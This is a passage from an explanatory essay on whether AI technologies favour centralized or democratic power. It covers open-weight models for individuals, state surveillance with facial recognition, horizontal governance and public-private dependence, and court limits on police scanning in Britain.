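AI is also useful to people who have little power. Lazar thinks language models could greatly help those who can't afford a lawyer or other expert, if the models prove reliable enough. People can keep their questions private by running an open-weight model on their own computer. A journalist could use one to search leaked documents, or a dissident to translate a banned article. The best models that fit on a gaming graphics card are perhaps a year behind the most advanced models, but that gap matters little for such tasks.

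However, no study comparable to the one on facial recognition in China has examined how local models affect political power. People can use these models without permission, but we don't know how often they use them to challenge an employer or an official, or how often they succeed.

Governments may also gain more from AI than their citizens do. In Patel's view, AI lets everyone do more with the assets and authority they already have, and the state starts with a monopoly on violence. A citizen and a police force may use the same model, but only the police can arrest someone based on its answer. Citizens could use AI to find corruption in public accounts, but they would still need a court, a newspaper or an election to do anything about it.

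Wide access to AI can also give individuals more power over one another. A gaming card with about a fifth of an H100's speed could process frames from about 40 cameras at Patel's rate, so an employer or a landlord could watch a whole building without sending anything to a cloud company. Decentralizing surveillance in this way would hardly make the people under it freer.

### Government offices and their suppliers

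Using AI inside a government may require an organization very different from a chain of command. Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) apply Winner's essay to this case in *Artificial Intentions* and argue that AI needs data, expertise and infrastructure, and therefore requires a more horizontal form of governance, in which organizations work alongside one another instead of under a single superior. For instance, a tax office that wants to use AI to find fraud may need another agency's records, a university's advice and a company's servers.

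Keymolen and van der Haak also argue that AI encourages partnerships between government and business. A ministry that can't build its own system has to buy one, and may then depend on the seller to explain, repair and update it. They warn that this can increase the power of private companies and deepen existing inequalities. Horizontal governance is not necessarily democratic, because voters can't remove a supplier as they can a minister. It is also unclear how much of this arrangement AI requires. A government could train its own specialists and run open-weight models on publicly owned computers, though it would still have to coordinate the agencies that hold the data.

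In *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, Neff (2025) argues that today's AI is anti-democratic in four ways. It centralizes control, it encourages politicians to put economic growth before everything else, its promoters value efficiency over accountability, and it gives great power to companies that don't answer to the public. As evidence of centralization, she notes that two American companies control 55 percent of the world's cloud computing capacity.

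Only the first of these could come from AI's technical needs, because large models run most cheaply in large data centers. The other three are about how politicians and companies promote and govern AI, and Neff thinks people can change that. She finds hope in how workers adapt or resist AI tools, and calls for technology with public accountability built in. If that is possible, AI is closer to the flexible technologies Winner described, whose effects depend on their design, than to the bomb as he described it.

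### The same cameras in Britain

British police also use live facial recognition. Neff mentions that they have scanned crowds on London streets, at a Beyoncé concert and at a Formula One race. But a man whose face South Wales Police may have scanned was able to take the force to court, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. Police later resumed scanning under revised rules. The technology thus works in a democracy too, and courts there can limit its use, but the British courts did not stop it from spreading.

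Facial recognition doesn't need an authoritarian state, and neither do language models, which companies sell under very different kinds of government. This is strong evidence that AI doesn't require a particular kind of government in the society around it. Authoritarian rule doesn't need AI either, since the Stasi supported it with paper files.

A compatibility claim is more convincing for some uses of AI. Surveillance suits a central authority because the police already have access to many cameras and records and can act on what they find. The Chinese study suggests that AI makes such an authority more effective, and falling prices will remove one of the practical limits on surveillance. The claim would be stronger if AI could replace soldiers and officials, since rulers would then need less cooperation from the people they govern.

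The evidence does not show that AI as a whole requires centralized rule, or that it is generally compatible with it. The same model can help the police search camera footage and help a defendant prepare an appeal. Which of them gains more depends largely on what each could already do and on whether a court will hear the appeal.
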